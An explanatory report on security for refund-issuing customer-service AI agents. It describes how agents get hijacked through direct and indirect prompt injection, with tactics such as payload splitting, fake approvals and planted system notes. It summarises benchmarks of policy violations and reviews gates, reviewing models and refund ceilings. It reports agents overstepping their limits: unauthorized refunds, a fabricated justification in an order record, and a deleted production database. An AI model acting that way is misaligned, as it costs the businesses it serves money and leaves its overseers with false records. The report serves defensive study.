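# Hard limits on customer-service AI agents: refund ceilings and hijacked sessions

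## What authority does a customer-service agent hold, and how is its session hijacked?

A customer-service AI agent is a language model that converses with a company's customers and can also act on their requests, such as by looking up an order, changing a delivery address or issuing a refund. Agents that move money are newer than chatbots that only answer questions, and payment companies now supply ready-made tools for building them. In June 2025, PayPal added a refund tool to its toolkit for developers of customer-service agents (Tavakoli, 2025).

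Most people who ask for a refund want what the company owes them, but some want more, and a few will work hard to get it. A company can give its agent rules about who gets what, but agents sometimes break their rules, and a determined customer can make that more likely. A hard limit is a restriction that ordinary software enforces on every action the agent attempts, whatever the conversation contains. The main example is a refund ceiling, which is the most the agent can refund in one conversation.

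### How a conversation becomes a refund

A language model produces text and has no direct access to the bank or the order database. To let it act, developers write a list of tools, giving each a name, a description and the inputs it needs; a refund tool might need an order number and an amount. Their program sends this list to the model with the customer's message. If the model outputs a plain reply, the program shows it to the customer. If the output contains a tool call, which is a structured request such as refund $25 on order 5512, the program runs the operation, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The model may then produce one or more further tool calls, and the process repeats until it produces a plain reply.

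Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." Anthropic runs a few tools, such as web search, on its own servers, but a tool that accesses a shop's order system runs on the shop's code. OpenAI's equivalent guide, *Function calling*, describes such code as taking "actions suggested by the model".

The shop's program doesn't have to carry out a refund the model suggests. But "suggested" is a little misleading, because in the simplest build the developers wrote the program to pass any well-formed refund request to the payment system. The code doesn't check whether the customer deserves the money, because the developers left that question to the model. Anthropic likens a tool call to any other call from one piece of software to another, except that a language model picks the function "based on the conversation",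 half of which the customer writes.

A gate is ordinary code, outside the model, that allows or refuses each requested tool call before it runs.

### Instructions and authority

The company's rules also reach the model as text. Developers place a block of instructions, the system prompt, before the customer's first message, such as "Refund only damaged goods, and never more than $50." These instructions affect what the model is likely to produce, but they don't restrict what the program will run. If the refund tool accepts any amount, an agent instructed to refund no more than $50 will still issue a $500 refund if its output requests one.

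Security depends on the agent's authority, meaning the set of effects it can complete without anyone else's decision. Unlike in everyday usage, this includes effects the agent is not permitted to cause. A clerk who can steal from the till without anyone's help has the authority to do so in this sense.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026), a guide for corporate security chiefs, offers three measures of how much is at stake. An agent's reachable surface is the data and systems it can access, the actions it can take and the places it can send things. Its effective blast radius is the damage it could still do with all the company's controls working. The third measure, maximum completed effect, is the worst outcome it can bring about before someone or something independent of it has to decide.

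OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Its reachable surface is broad because it may read sensitive records and prepare messages for people outside the company. Independent approval of each message limits what the agent can send, but what it has read may still leak through another path the company left open. Similarly, a refund agent's reachable surface may include every order in the database, while its maximum completed effect, in money, is the largest payout that goes through without anyone else's approval. A refund ceiling limits that payout directly but does much less to limit the rest of the blast radius, since an agent can do harm without issuing a refund.

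OpenAI also warns against the opposite mistake, treating ability as permission. Suppose an agent that pays invoices finds that a software subscription is about to lapse and renews it so that its work can continue. Even if the vendor is on the approved list and the amount is within the transaction limit, the renewal falls outside the agent's task because it commits the company to a contract. An employee would probably have recognised the new commitment and escalated it, and conventional software would have stopped because its rules did not cover the case. The agent may instead reason that it should pay. Similarly, the company can survive a refund below the ceiling but may not have meant to make it.

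Agents tend to end up with more authority than their work requires, and OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software risks, has a name for the result. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that enables damaging actions in response to "unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated outputs" from a model, regardless of why the model went wrong. OWASP traces it to three causes, which often occur together:

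- Excessive functionality: the tools do things the job does not need. A developer wants an agent to read documents and installs an extension that can also delete them.
- Excessive permissions: the tool's login opens too much. A tool meant to serve one user connects through an account that can see everybody's files.
- Excessive autonomy: a high-impact action goes through with no independent check.

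A badly built refund agent could have a tool that also issues gift cards, a payment login that works on any customer's orders, and the autonomy to pay out $400 without staff review. A refund ceiling mostly limits that autonomy. If a company adds only a ceiling, the agent can still issue gift cards and use its login on any customer's orders.

Practitioners now take the problem more seriously. Excessive agency rose from sixth to third in the August 2026 edition of OWASP's list, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). In OWASP's announcement of the edition (2026), the list's founder, Steve Wilson, urged companies to assume that AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled" and to set enforceable controls on what it can access, decide and do.

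### The hijacked session

A session is one continuous conversation between a customer and the agent, together with the identity and permissions that the company's software attaches to it, such as which account the customer holds and which orders they may see. A session is hijacked when an adversary, rather than the company's rules, determines which tool calls the agent makes. An adversary can do this in three ways, none of which requires access to the company's computers.

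In the simplest kind of hijacking, the attacker is the customer, who may be an ordinary shopper. They have logged in to their own account, may have a real order, and want money the policy denies them. Direct injection is the manipulation of an agent through what the customer types. It includes plain persuasion (a sob story, a claim to be a manager) as well as more technical-looking tricks. Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, calls this behaviour "profit-seeking" and collected 100 scripts for it across ten areas of customer service. Some scripts have the agent play a role. Others use payload splitting, which breaks a forbidden instruction into harmless-looking pieces and then induces the agent to put them together and act on them.

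An impostor in someone else's account is a different problem, because the agent can help the impostor without breaking any rule. The impostor gets in with a stolen password or by some other means, then talks to the agent as the account's owner. The software has attached the owner's identity to the session, so a request that would be proper from the owner looks proper from the impostor. The request can be an ordinary one, without the signs that might give away a made-up story. The loss may also fall on another customer rather than on the company.

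A session can also be hijacked when the person typing is honest. In indirect injection, someone tries to steer the agent by writing into other text it reads as it works, such as order notes and emails. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV instructing the recruiter's model to approve it for interview. In a shop, the equivalent might be an order note that reads like a message from head office and calls for full refunds on the account.

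Text can do this because of how developers assemble a model's input. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, explains that current agents generally combine the developer's trusted instructions and the task data into one input, with no clear separation between them. According to David C, the model itself has no separate categories for instructions and data, and only predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one). Developers can train a model to favour the system prompt, and they can label text that comes from outside. David C regards these measures as adding a distinction to a technology that lacks it, and doubts that anyone will ever completely eliminate the vulnerability.

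Injection ranks first on OWASP's 2026 list, but Infosecurity Magazine notes that it would miss the top ten if the ranking used only recorded incidents. OWASP's explanation is that companies defend hard against injection, so few clean exploits reach a public database. That may well be right, but the count would be about as low if most attackers had not yet tried. We can't infer much from either explanation about the risk to a shop that has just given its agent a refund tool, because the chance to get cash gives attackers a reason to try.

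The word "hijacking" has two other uses. NIST reserves "agent hijacking" for indirect injection, which excludes a customer who talks an agent into a refund. A broader sense that includes this customer is more useful for refunds, because the payment system receives the same tool call whoever was behind it. The other use is older and concerns websites. After a login, a site gives the visitor's browser a token, often in a cookie, to recognise that visitor from one request to the next. OWASP's *Session hijacking attack* describes the attack as stealing or predicting a valid token to get in without permission. That attack takes over a login, whereas hijacking an agent's session means taking over its choice of tool calls, which a customer can do from their own account with their own cookie. The two are connected because an impostor can get in with a stolen cookie.

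### The confused deputy and least privilege

The underlying fault predates language models. Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates programmers' code, kept usage statistics in its home directory, so the operating system let it write files there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and when one of them named the billing file, the compiler overwrote the billing records. The compiler's code was correct when it was written, but Hardy argues that the compiler "serves two masters". It held some authority from the user and some from the company, and had no way to keep them apart. Hardy's remedy was to make every request carry the particular authority behind it, so that the compiler would open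 the debugging file on the user's authority alone. A customer-service agent is a similar deputy, because it acts on a customer's words with the company's power to pay. David C thinks Hardy's kind of remedy is not enough for a language model, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". On that view, a company has to plan for whatever damage an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

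If an agent will sometimes follow instructions from the wrong party, the obvious safeguard is to give it less power to misuse. Under least privilege, a principle of computer security since the 1970s, every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. OWASP applies this to agents: one that recommends products may need to read the product table, but it should have no access to other tables and no ability to change anything. David C passes on a stricter version, from an exchange between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model that processes information from some party drops to that party's privileges. That rule suits an agent that reads email from strangers, but it works badly for refunds. Customers can't issue their own refunds, so an agent with only a customer's privileges couldn't issue any either. A company that wants its agent to settle refunds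 in conversation has to give it more power than the customer has, and then decide how much more. One way to set the amount is a session ceiling, the largest total the agent may refund in one session.

The worked examples that follow use an invented shop. Order A cost $120, and the shop has already refunded $30 of it. Order B cost $200, and the shop has refunded none of it. The session ceiling is $150.

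## How often do hostile customers get an agent to break its rules?

Researchers have mostly used simulations to measure how often hostile customers get an agent to break its rules. One language model plays the customer, another plays the agent, and the researchers check what the agent did. In the most recent of these tests, agents did something their policy forbade in about 17% of hostile conversations, though the rate for the best model was 6%.

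### A customer who cannot see the policy

In *TACT-Bench*, Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a simulated shop with a customer database, a written policy and 33 tools. They devised 17 situations in which a customer wants something the policy explicitly forbids. Some customers want money, such as a refund without returning the item, or a refund paid to a new gift card at an unfamiliar email address. Others want access or information, such as a new recovery email on an account or a record of pharmacy purchases. The researchers made nine versions of each situation by varying the names, orders and other details, which gave 153 hostile conversations for each model.

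GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, played the customer. Roughly like a real customer in a chat window, it received the agent's replies but not the policy, the list of tools or the agent's tool calls. It adapted to each reply and continued after refusals, sending about nine messages per conversation on average. Six models played the agent, each with the whole policy. Their failure rates ranged from 28% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 48% for Mistral Large 3.

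"Failure" covers more here than giving in. An agent failed if it took a forbidden action, but it also failed if it resisted the customer and then didn't complete the legitimate part of the request. In the gift-card situation, for example, a customer who has run out of ways to press for a new card asks for the refund on a card already on the account, which the policy allows. An agent that refuses this too has failed. Hashemi Rad and colleagues also report the two outcomes separately, as percentages of hostile conversations:

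| Agent model | Any failure | Unauthorized action | Legitimate part left undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.2 | 6.0 | 22.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33.6 | 13.4 | 20.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.9 | 12.4 | 23.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 42.5 | 23.5 | 19.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 47.1 | 23.5 | 23.5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48.4 | 24.8 | 23.5 |
| Average | 39.3 | 17.3 | 22.0 |

The models differed little in how often they left legitimate work undone. Mistral Large 3 took unauthorized actions about four times as often as Opus 4.8, which accounts for nearly all of the 20-point gap between them.

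The broad failure rate can also mislead because it counts wrongful refusals as failures. In eight of the 17 situations, a correct ending includes completing something the policy allows. An agent that refused every request would therefore fail in 47% of conversations without doing anything forbidden, and would score about the same as GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers defend the broad count by arguing that turning away a legitimate customer does real harm. That makes it a fair measure of customer service, but the 17.3% figure is closer to what a company needs when setting a refund ceiling, since a ceiling limits payouts and does nothing for a customer whom the agent wrongly turned away.

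Even the narrower figure covers more than stolen refunds. It includes payouts, account changes, disclosures and any call to a forbidden tool, even one that left the shop's records unchanged, such as sending a password-reset link to the wrong address.

Some of the unauthorized actions would be hard to spot afterwards. In one conversation, an agent shipped a replacement sofa without arranging to collect the damaged one, and gave as its reason the finding of a technician who had never visited. To anyone auditing the order, the decision would have looked properly documented. In another conversation, however, Opus 4.8 refused a customer who spent fifteen turns trying to redirect a $129.99 refund, and then completed the return in the permitted way.

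Some agents also break rules when nobody is attacking them. The researchers paired each hostile situation with honest requests of a similar kind, and the six models completed 87% to 97% of these honest requests correctly. GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3, open-weight models that anyone can download and run, called a forbidden tool in 4% to 7% of the honest conversations and three to five times as often when the customer was hostile. The other three models called no forbidden tools for honest customers.

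How often an agent fails depends heavily on what the customer wants. When customers tried to return an item after the deadline (in one case a $549 smartwatch), the three open-weight models failed at least 89% of the time and the other three never failed. No model failed when customers tried to return a final-sale item. When customers wanted a refund without a return, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash failed every time under the broad definition of failure. A shop's risk therefore depends on which of these requests its agent has the tools to grant, so it can't be judged from an average over 17 situations.

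The average also rests on only 17 situations. The nine versions of each situation tend to turn out alike, so they give less information than 153 unrelated conversations would. When Hashemi Rad and colleagues allowed for this, the 95% interval for the average failure rate ran from 24% to 55%. For a single model, the margin was about 18 percentage points either way. The gap between Opus 4.8 and Mistral Large 3 is probably real, but the order of the models between them may be due to chance.

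The result also depends on the simulated attacker. When GPT-5.6 Sol had only a goal and the relevant facts, with no prepared approach, the average failure rate was 20%, about half the rate for the full attack. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced it as the customer in the full attack, failure rates for the three agents tested fell by one to five percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol refused to play a fraudster in eight conversations, which the researchers excluded. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played all eight, and the agent failed in every one, so the exclusions probably made the agents look slightly safer than they were. Nobody has compared these simulated customers with practised human fraudsters on the same tasks, so the human rate could be higher or lower.

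### An honest request first

In a second set of tests, the customer first made an honest request, such as naming an approved friend to collect an order, and then made an unrelated, forbidden one. The average failure rate rose by 17 percentage points, to 56%, and the rate rose for all six models. Opus 4.8's rate went from 28% to 42%, and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 42% to 66%.

The rise was uneven. When customers sought a promotional credit they weren't entitled to, failures rose from 7% of conversations to 91%. Of the 17 situations, 13 became harder for the agents, one stayed the same and three became slightly easier. The researchers' 95% interval for the average rise runs from 6 to 30 percentage points, so the direction is much more certain than the size.

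Hashemi Rad and colleagues think that completing an honest request makes the agent more trusting, and they tested two other explanations. To check whether the agent does worse simply because the conversation is longer, they stretched the original attacks over more messages. This did not raise the failure rate for either of the two models they tried. To check whether the agent loses track of its policy, they sent it the full policy again just before the forbidden request. The overall failure rate was 51% with the reminder and 50% without it.

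Trust is a plausible explanation for what remains, but not the only one. GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote every attack for these paired conversations, with a new customer and new records, and the rewriting may have made some of them stronger. The 17-point rise is in the broad failure rate, so it can't be added to the 17.3% for unauthorized actions.

The opening request takes an attacker almost no effort. A company that relaxed its controls for customers who had already made one reasonable request might therefore be relaxing them just before an attack. In the original tests, two published defences that added checks on the agent lowered the average failure rate by only eight and nine points.

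### Earlier tests with better and worse informed attackers

IBM researchers had run a harsher test in June 2025. In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) let an attacker they called CRAFT read the agent's entire policy and plan around it before the conversation began. Their test set, τ-break, adapts τ-bench, in which simulated customers of an airline and a shop make requests without trying to deceive anyone. For the airline, they used 20 requests that the policy forbade. For the shop, they added a rule that the agent must verify a customer's identity before sensitive actions, and tested it with 30 requests. They ran each case four times and counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the specific forbidden action. Their success rate is therefore more comparable to TACT-Bench's rate of unauthorized actions than to its rate of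 broad failures.

Against GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, CRAFT succeeded in 70% of airline attempts. In 85% of the airline cases, at least one of the four attempts worked. Against the other four agent models, CRAFT succeeded in 54% to 80% of single attempts. A simulated customer with no strategy got GPT-4o to take the forbidden action 42.5% of the time, so much of the weakness was a tendency to grant improper requests even when the customer used no special tactics.

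Knowing the policy helped the attacker. Without the component that picked out the relevant rules, CRAFT's success rate against GPT-4o fell from 70% to 55%. Real customers probably fall somewhere between the attackers in the two studies, since they can read a shop's published returns policy but usually not the agent's internal instructions.

Attacks succeeded much less often in the shop tests. A single attempt succeeded 2.5% of the time against GPT-4o and 31.7% against Qwen2.5, the model that did worst. Nakash and colleagues also report how often at least one of four attempts succeeded, which was 6.7% for GPT-4o and 46.7% for Qwen2.5. It may be easier for a model to stick to a rule with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a customer has proved who they are, than to an airline's many conditions on fares and cancellations. But the two settings also differed in the attacks used, and a comparison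 of 20 cases with 30 is weak support for a general claim.

Most of these models are now well out of date, so the 70% is a historical figure. It still shows how much an attacker can gain from preparation, because the unprepared customer reached 42.5% with the same agent, policy and requests.

Zhang's December 2025 benchmark of 100 attack scripts restricted the attacker far more. Each script was a single message, and Zhang scored only the agent's first reply. The agents had no tools, so they could not pay out anything. Two judge models rated how far each reply went along with the attack, from 0 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counted as a success.

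By that measure, attacks succeeded 26.5% of the time against DeepSeek v3.2, 22.5% against GPT-5, 14% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% against GPT-4o and 6.5% against Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5 did worse than the older GPT-4o, so a company can't assume that a newer model from the same developer will be harder to manipulate.

The kind of business mattered more than the model. Attacks succeeded about 56% of the time on the airline agent, 28% on the hotel front desk, and 2% on the second-hand marketplace. The shopping hotline was in a middle group with rates of 13% to 17%. With 100 scripts spread over ten businesses, each rate is based on few examples. Still, both Zhang and the IBM researchers found airline agents the easiest to push into breaking their rules, which is some reason to think that a policy's complexity matters.

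GPT-4o broke its rules in 8.5% of attacks in one study and 70% in the other. Most of that gap must come from differences between the tests. The first study gave the attacker one message and averaged the results over ten kinds of business. The second tested only an airline, which is harder to defend than the average of those ten, and gave an attacker who had studied the rules up to 30 turns. Because the first study scored only the agent's first reply, its figure may be too high, since an agent can agree to a request and never make the tool call that carries it out. It may also be too low, since a customer whose first message fails can send another.

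Zhang's results are also somewhat less certain because the judges, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were among the models tested. Zhang adjusted for differences between the judges, and they ranked the kinds of attack in nearly the same order, but both could still be wrong. TACT-Bench and τ-break avoid most of this problem by checking which tools the agent called.

### What developers report about injection

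Developers also publish prompt injection results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. These tests cover settings such as coding and operating a computer, so they don't measure how a model handles a customer who wants a refund. They do show how much the same model's resistance can vary between settings.

VentureBeat reports that, in the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, none of 200 injection attempts succeeded in a tightly constrained coding environment. When the model worked through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without the extra safeguards and 57.1% with them. A developer could truthfully quote only the coding result, but a shop would learn very little from it about an agent with different tools.

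The June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is more favourable. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success yet on an injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. But across its tests of malicious attacks on agents, Anthropic found both models broadly comparable to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 took an unauthorized action in 6% of TACT-Bench's hostile conversations, so 6% is a reasonable first guess for the two later models until someone tests them on TACT-Bench.

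Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.2, which *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) introduced as the world's most powerful model. TACT-Bench did not include it, and GPT-5's result in Zhang's benchmark suggests that a more powerful model isn't necessarily more resistant to hostile customers. A company choosing a model today would do better to test it with its own policy and tools than to rely on results from an older model or a different task.

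### A shop with real customers

Software played the customer in all of the shop and airline tests, but in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), staff at the company's San Francisco office bought real goods from a small shop run by a model. The model, a modified version of Claude nicknamed Claudius, set prices and dealt with customers through workplace chat. The shop lost money. Anthropic reported that staff talked the model into issuing numerous discount codes and lowering prices it had already quoted. It also gave some items away, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube.

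For a second phase, Anthropic moved Claudius to newer models, gave it better tools for tracking costs and customers, and made a second agent its manager. The shop's finances improved. Once the manager was in place, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, even though both meant giving up all the revenue.

The manager refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to go easy on a customer, and approved about eight times as many. Anthropic points out that the two agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. It suspects that the shop may have started to make money in spite of its manager. The figures don't show how many of the extra refunds were undeserved, but they should still worry a company that plans to have one agent approve another's refunds, or that restricts only one kind of concession.

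Claudius remained easy to fool in the second phase. Staff tried to buy gold bars from it below the market price. They also persuaded it, with no evidence, that a colleague had won an election to be the shop's chief executive, and the project's human overseers had to step in. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* also found ways to get things for free when Anthropic handed them the shop.

Project Vend doesn't provide a success rate because Anthropic didn't count the attempts. Its customers were also unusual, since many were amusing themselves or deliberately testing the system, and they had little to gain beyond snacks and novelties. Anthropic had added no special defences against manipulation, and the models (Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4.0 and 4.5) date from 2025. Still, the project provides evidence, which the simulations don't, that ordinary people can talk an agent into real losses without a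 prepared script.

It also shows how hard it is to tell from falling losses whether an agent has become more resistant or its customers have stopped trying. Anthropic credits better instructions for some of the drop in unwise discounts, but adds that staff "had begun to tire of pressuring Claudius for deals".

### From test results to losses

The rates in these studies cover only what happens once an attack is under way. A company's losses also depend on how often customers attack.

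Suppose an agent handles 10,000 conversations a month and takes an unauthorized action in 17.3% of the hostile ones, the TACT-Bench average. If one conversation in 1,000 is hostile, the company can expect about two unauthorized actions a month. If one in 20 is hostile, it can expect about 87. Both shares are hypothetical, and the research gives no good basis for choosing between them. The share could also rise quickly if people heard that a particular shop's agent often granted requests it should refuse.

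The benchmarks can't fill this gap, because researchers chose the attacks. Every hostile conversation in TACT-Bench involves something that the policy forbids but the agent's tools make possible. Real customers' requests aren't spread evenly across the benchmark's 17 situations. Customers who want money will presumably favour whichever request works best, and many who could attack the agent will never think of trying.

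A company's own records would show a sudden jump in refunds, but they are less useful for counting attacks that worked. A refund won by deception can look much like any other, and the agent may itself have written the false reason into the file, as in the case of the replacement sofa.

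## Why must the limit sit outside the model?

A company that can't count the attacks on its agent can still limit what each one costs. The limit has to hold in every conversation, because the company won't know which ones are hostile. The company can put the limit in the agent's instructions, in a second model that reviews the agent's tool calls, in a gate, or in the payment system. These options differ mainly in how much of the decision depends on text an attacker can write.

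Suppose an attacker has persuaded the invented shop's agent to refund the full $200 for order B, although the session ceiling is $150:

| Where the limit sits | What an attacker who controls the conversation can still change | The $200 refund |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's instructions | Whether the agent follows the limit at all, and the size and number of refunds | Succeeds if the agent requests it |
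| A reviewing model | The claims and documents the reviewer judges by, and so possibly its verdict | Succeeds if the reviewer wrongly approves it |
| A gate in code | Which refunds the agent requests and what reasons it gives, but not the ceiling | Fails, because $200 is above the ceiling |
| The payment system | The same as with a gate | Succeeds, unless the system also receives the total for the session |

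Instructions are the weakest place to put a limit, because the model may not follow them. In *From Alignment to Access Control*, Baracaldo (2026) calls relying on them "Pretty Please" enforcement. One of Baracaldo's examples is a coding agent that deleted a production database after being clearly told not to change anything. Baracaldo thinks the method has spread because developers can write any rule into a prompt and appear to have enforced it.

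For some rules, there is no better method than relying on the model. Researchers are still studying what counts as sycophancy in a model, so nobody can write code that reliably prevents it. But code can enforce a refund ceiling, because checking whether a $200 refund exceeds a $150 limit takes no judgement.

### A $1,200 refund, with and without a cap

Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do with a refund request that is too large in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. The researchers work at Skilder, which sells software for controlling which tools agents can use. For each set-up, they ran six models ten times each, for a total of 60 trials. In each trial, a support operator asked for an immediate $1,200 refund for a business customer. The correct response was to refund nothing and escalate the request.

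In the simplest set-up, the agent had every tool, a generic system prompt and no limit beyond hints in the tool descriptions. It issued a refund in 54 of the 60 trials and responded correctly in three.

In another setup, a coordinating agent passed the request to specialist agents, each with written instructions for its own area. The specialists responded correctly in 57 of 60 trials. Good instructions evidently help a great deal, at least when the request is plain and nobody is applying pressure. But no software outside the models would have stopped a specialist that requested the full $1,200. When the researchers made only the support specialist available, correct responses fell to 54. In the other six trials, the specialist issued a $500 refund that nobody had asked for.

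The researchers then tested Skilder's own design, in which code refused any single refund above $500, and none went through. But the agents responded correctly in only 48 trials. In nine they issued an unrequested $500 refund, and in three they refunded nothing but didn't escalate properly. The cap limited the cost of these mistakes but didn't prevent them. To do that, the researchers would have needed another rule, such as one requiring a manager's recorded approval.

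The cap held in all 60 trials, but it was tested in only one, when an agent attempted a refund above $500. The researchers also simulated the access-control software and the customer data, and their company has an interest in the result. These weaknesses cast little doubt on whether code can check a refund against a limit. The more informative finding is how often agents misjudged a refund when nobody was trying to fool them.

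The $500 limit also applied only to each call. Three calls, for $500, $500 and $200, would have paid out the whole $1,200 within the limit, so a company that wants to limit its loss per conversation also needs a session ceiling.

Stettler and colleagues did include some pressure in a separate test. After an ordinary support request, the user claimed that a manager had verbally approved deleting some user accounts, and urged the agent to hurry. Agents with every tool carried out a destructive action in 23 of 60 trials, and specialists did so in three. Agents without access to the deletion tools did so in none. Removing a tool is the strictest limit available, but a shop that wants its agent to issue refunds can't remove the refund tool.

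### Rules about what must come first

Code can also enforce the order of steps. In another of the Skilder tests, a customer wanted a refund after a service outage. Under the policy, the agent had to check what the customer was entitled to, open a ticket, offer a 30-day extension and then offer a 50% service credit. The agent could refund up to $500 only if the customer had declined both offers.

When the policy was available only as text, agents with every tool issued a refund too early in 9 of 30 trials, specialists in 18, and agents using Skilder's design in 5. The researchers then added code that blocked any refund until the earlier steps had taken place. They tested it on the agents with every tool and those using Skilder's design, and early refunds fell to 0 of 30 for each.

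This is better evidence than the $1,200 test because the code blocked refund attempts in 20 of the 60 trials. In 14 of those 20, the agent went on to complete a valid refund. The specialists had done best with the $1,200 request but did worst here, so good behaviour with one kind of refund is a poor guide to behaviour with another. The simple combination of all the tools and a gate completed 27 of 30 tasks correctly, compared with 24 for Skilder's own design. This result is easier to believe because it doesn't help sell the product.

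*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents AGENT-C, a more general tool of this kind. Developers use it to write rules about the order of tool calls and the contents of the shop's records. One rule might require the agent to identify the customer before it looks up an order, and require the order to belong to that customer. When the model proposes a call, AGENT-C adds it to the list of earlier calls and runs a solver, a program that tests whether a set of logical statements can all be true. If the call would break a rule, AGENT-C discards it and has the model generate another.

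In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send it there, although its instructions allowed refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. With AGENT-C in place, the agent refused and escalated.

Kamath and colleagues ran 17 hostile tasks in a simulated shop. Without AGENT-C, Sonnet 4.5 kept to the policy in 24% of attempts and did what the attacker wanted in 29%. The figures for GPT-5 were 71% and 4%. With AGENT-C, both models always kept to the policy and never did what the attacker wanted. These perfect scores are less impressive because the researchers had built the same policy into the tool. More encouragingly, the rules didn't get in the way of honest customers. Sonnet 4.5 completed 80% of their tasks with AGENT-C and 77% without it.

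The checks took time. With Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, the average honest task lasted 480 seconds with AGENT-C and 333 seconds without it.

The refund rule also shows how a coded rule can differ from the policy it implements. The policy allowed a refund to an existing gift card on the customer's account. The rule Kamath and colleagues print accepts any payment method with "gift_card" in its identifier. Unless another check confirmed who owned the card, an attacker could send a refund to a stranger's gift card without breaking that rule.

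### Which facts a rule can rely on

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, which records both what happened earlier and what each action may have depended on. Developers can therefore write a rule that stops an agent from emailing an outsider if the email draws on both an untrusted document and a secret file. They can also require that an approval come from the current session.

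The researchers tested the email rule by hiding instructions in a document that an agent had to summarise. The agent sent secret plans to the attacker in all five trials when only a prompt forbade leaks, and in none with FORGE. Five trials is very few, but FORGE also helped in a larger test on AgentDojo, a benchmark of indirect injection, where a set of its rules cut the attack success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%. With those rules, however, the agent completed far fewer legitimate tasks, 63% instead of 84%.

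In customer service, the rules interfere much less with the agent's work. On a newer version of τ-bench, with three models and honest customers, FORGE raised the share of completed airline tasks from 74.7% to 81.5% and of shop tasks from 86.3% to 87.4%. The gains came from tasks in which FORGE had blocked something. It explained each refusal, and the agent could often correct its mistake.

FORGE was also fast. With 32 agents running at once, the median check took 0.72 milliseconds as measured from the agent's side, and the median task took less than 7% longer. This shows that checking a rule in code can add little to a customer's wait. The times can't be compared fairly with AGENT-C's, which include having the model write new calls and come from a different model and benchmark.

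Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that FORGE enforces its rules if every relevant action passes through it and the facts it uses are accurate. Accuracy is harder to ensure when those facts come from the customer. Some of FORGE's airline rules depend on the customer's stated reason for cancelling, so an attacker can state a reason that qualifies. Its shop rules use facts such as an order's original payment method, which an attacker can't change by talking to the agent unless the agent has a tool that edits the record.

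A refund ceiling can rest entirely on facts of this kind. The gate needs the amount the customer paid, the amount the shop has already refunded and the amount the agent has refunded in this session. All three can come from the company's own systems.

### A second model as reviewer

Many other rules do depend on the conversation. An airline may require its agent to get the customer's explicit consent before booking, but the agent's call to the booking tool looks the same whether or not the customer agreed. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUARD*, point out that a check that receives only the call must treat both cases alike, so it will get one of them wrong. They found that 29 of 43 requirements in a simulated airline's policy depended on the conversation or on earlier tool results.

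The PolicyGuard system gives a second model the policy, a checklist and the whole conversation before the agent makes any call that would change a record. The second model either approves the call or blocks it and tells the agent what is missing.

Kang and colleagues tested it on 50 airline tasks with ordinary customers, counting a task as a success only if the agent got it right four times out of four. They compared it with ToolGuard, an earlier system that turns a written policy into checks in code:

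| Agent model | No added check | ToolGuard (code) | PolicyGuard (reviewing model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

ToolGuard made two of the three agents less reliable because it blocked too many calls. It blocked 71% to 79% of the calls that would have changed a record, while PolicyGuard blocked 37% to 58%. With only 50 tasks, some of the differences for individual models may be due to chance, though PolicyGuard's overall improvement probably isn't.

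For an airline's full policy, a reviewing model can do better than code. But the reviewer has to read what the customer writes, so a hostile customer can try to deceive it as well as the agent. Kang and colleagues tried three tricks on the 24 tasks in which the agent should refuse: a false claim that a supervisor had approved the request, a false claim that the customer had verified their identity, and a fake system note planted in a tool's results. Without the tricks, GPT-5.4 with PolicyGuard handled all 24 tasks correctly in all four attempts. With them, that fell to 88%, 96% and 92% of tasks, respectively. Under the same tricks, GPT-5.4 alone managed between 67% and 75%, so the reviewer helped. But the attacker used fixed lines and never adapted them after a refusal.

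In the main tests, Kang and colleagues also used the same model for the reviewer and the agent, so that a strong reviewer couldn't make up for a weak agent. That is sensible in an experiment, but in a real shop it risks giving the agent and reviewer the same blind spots, as in Anthropic's office shop.

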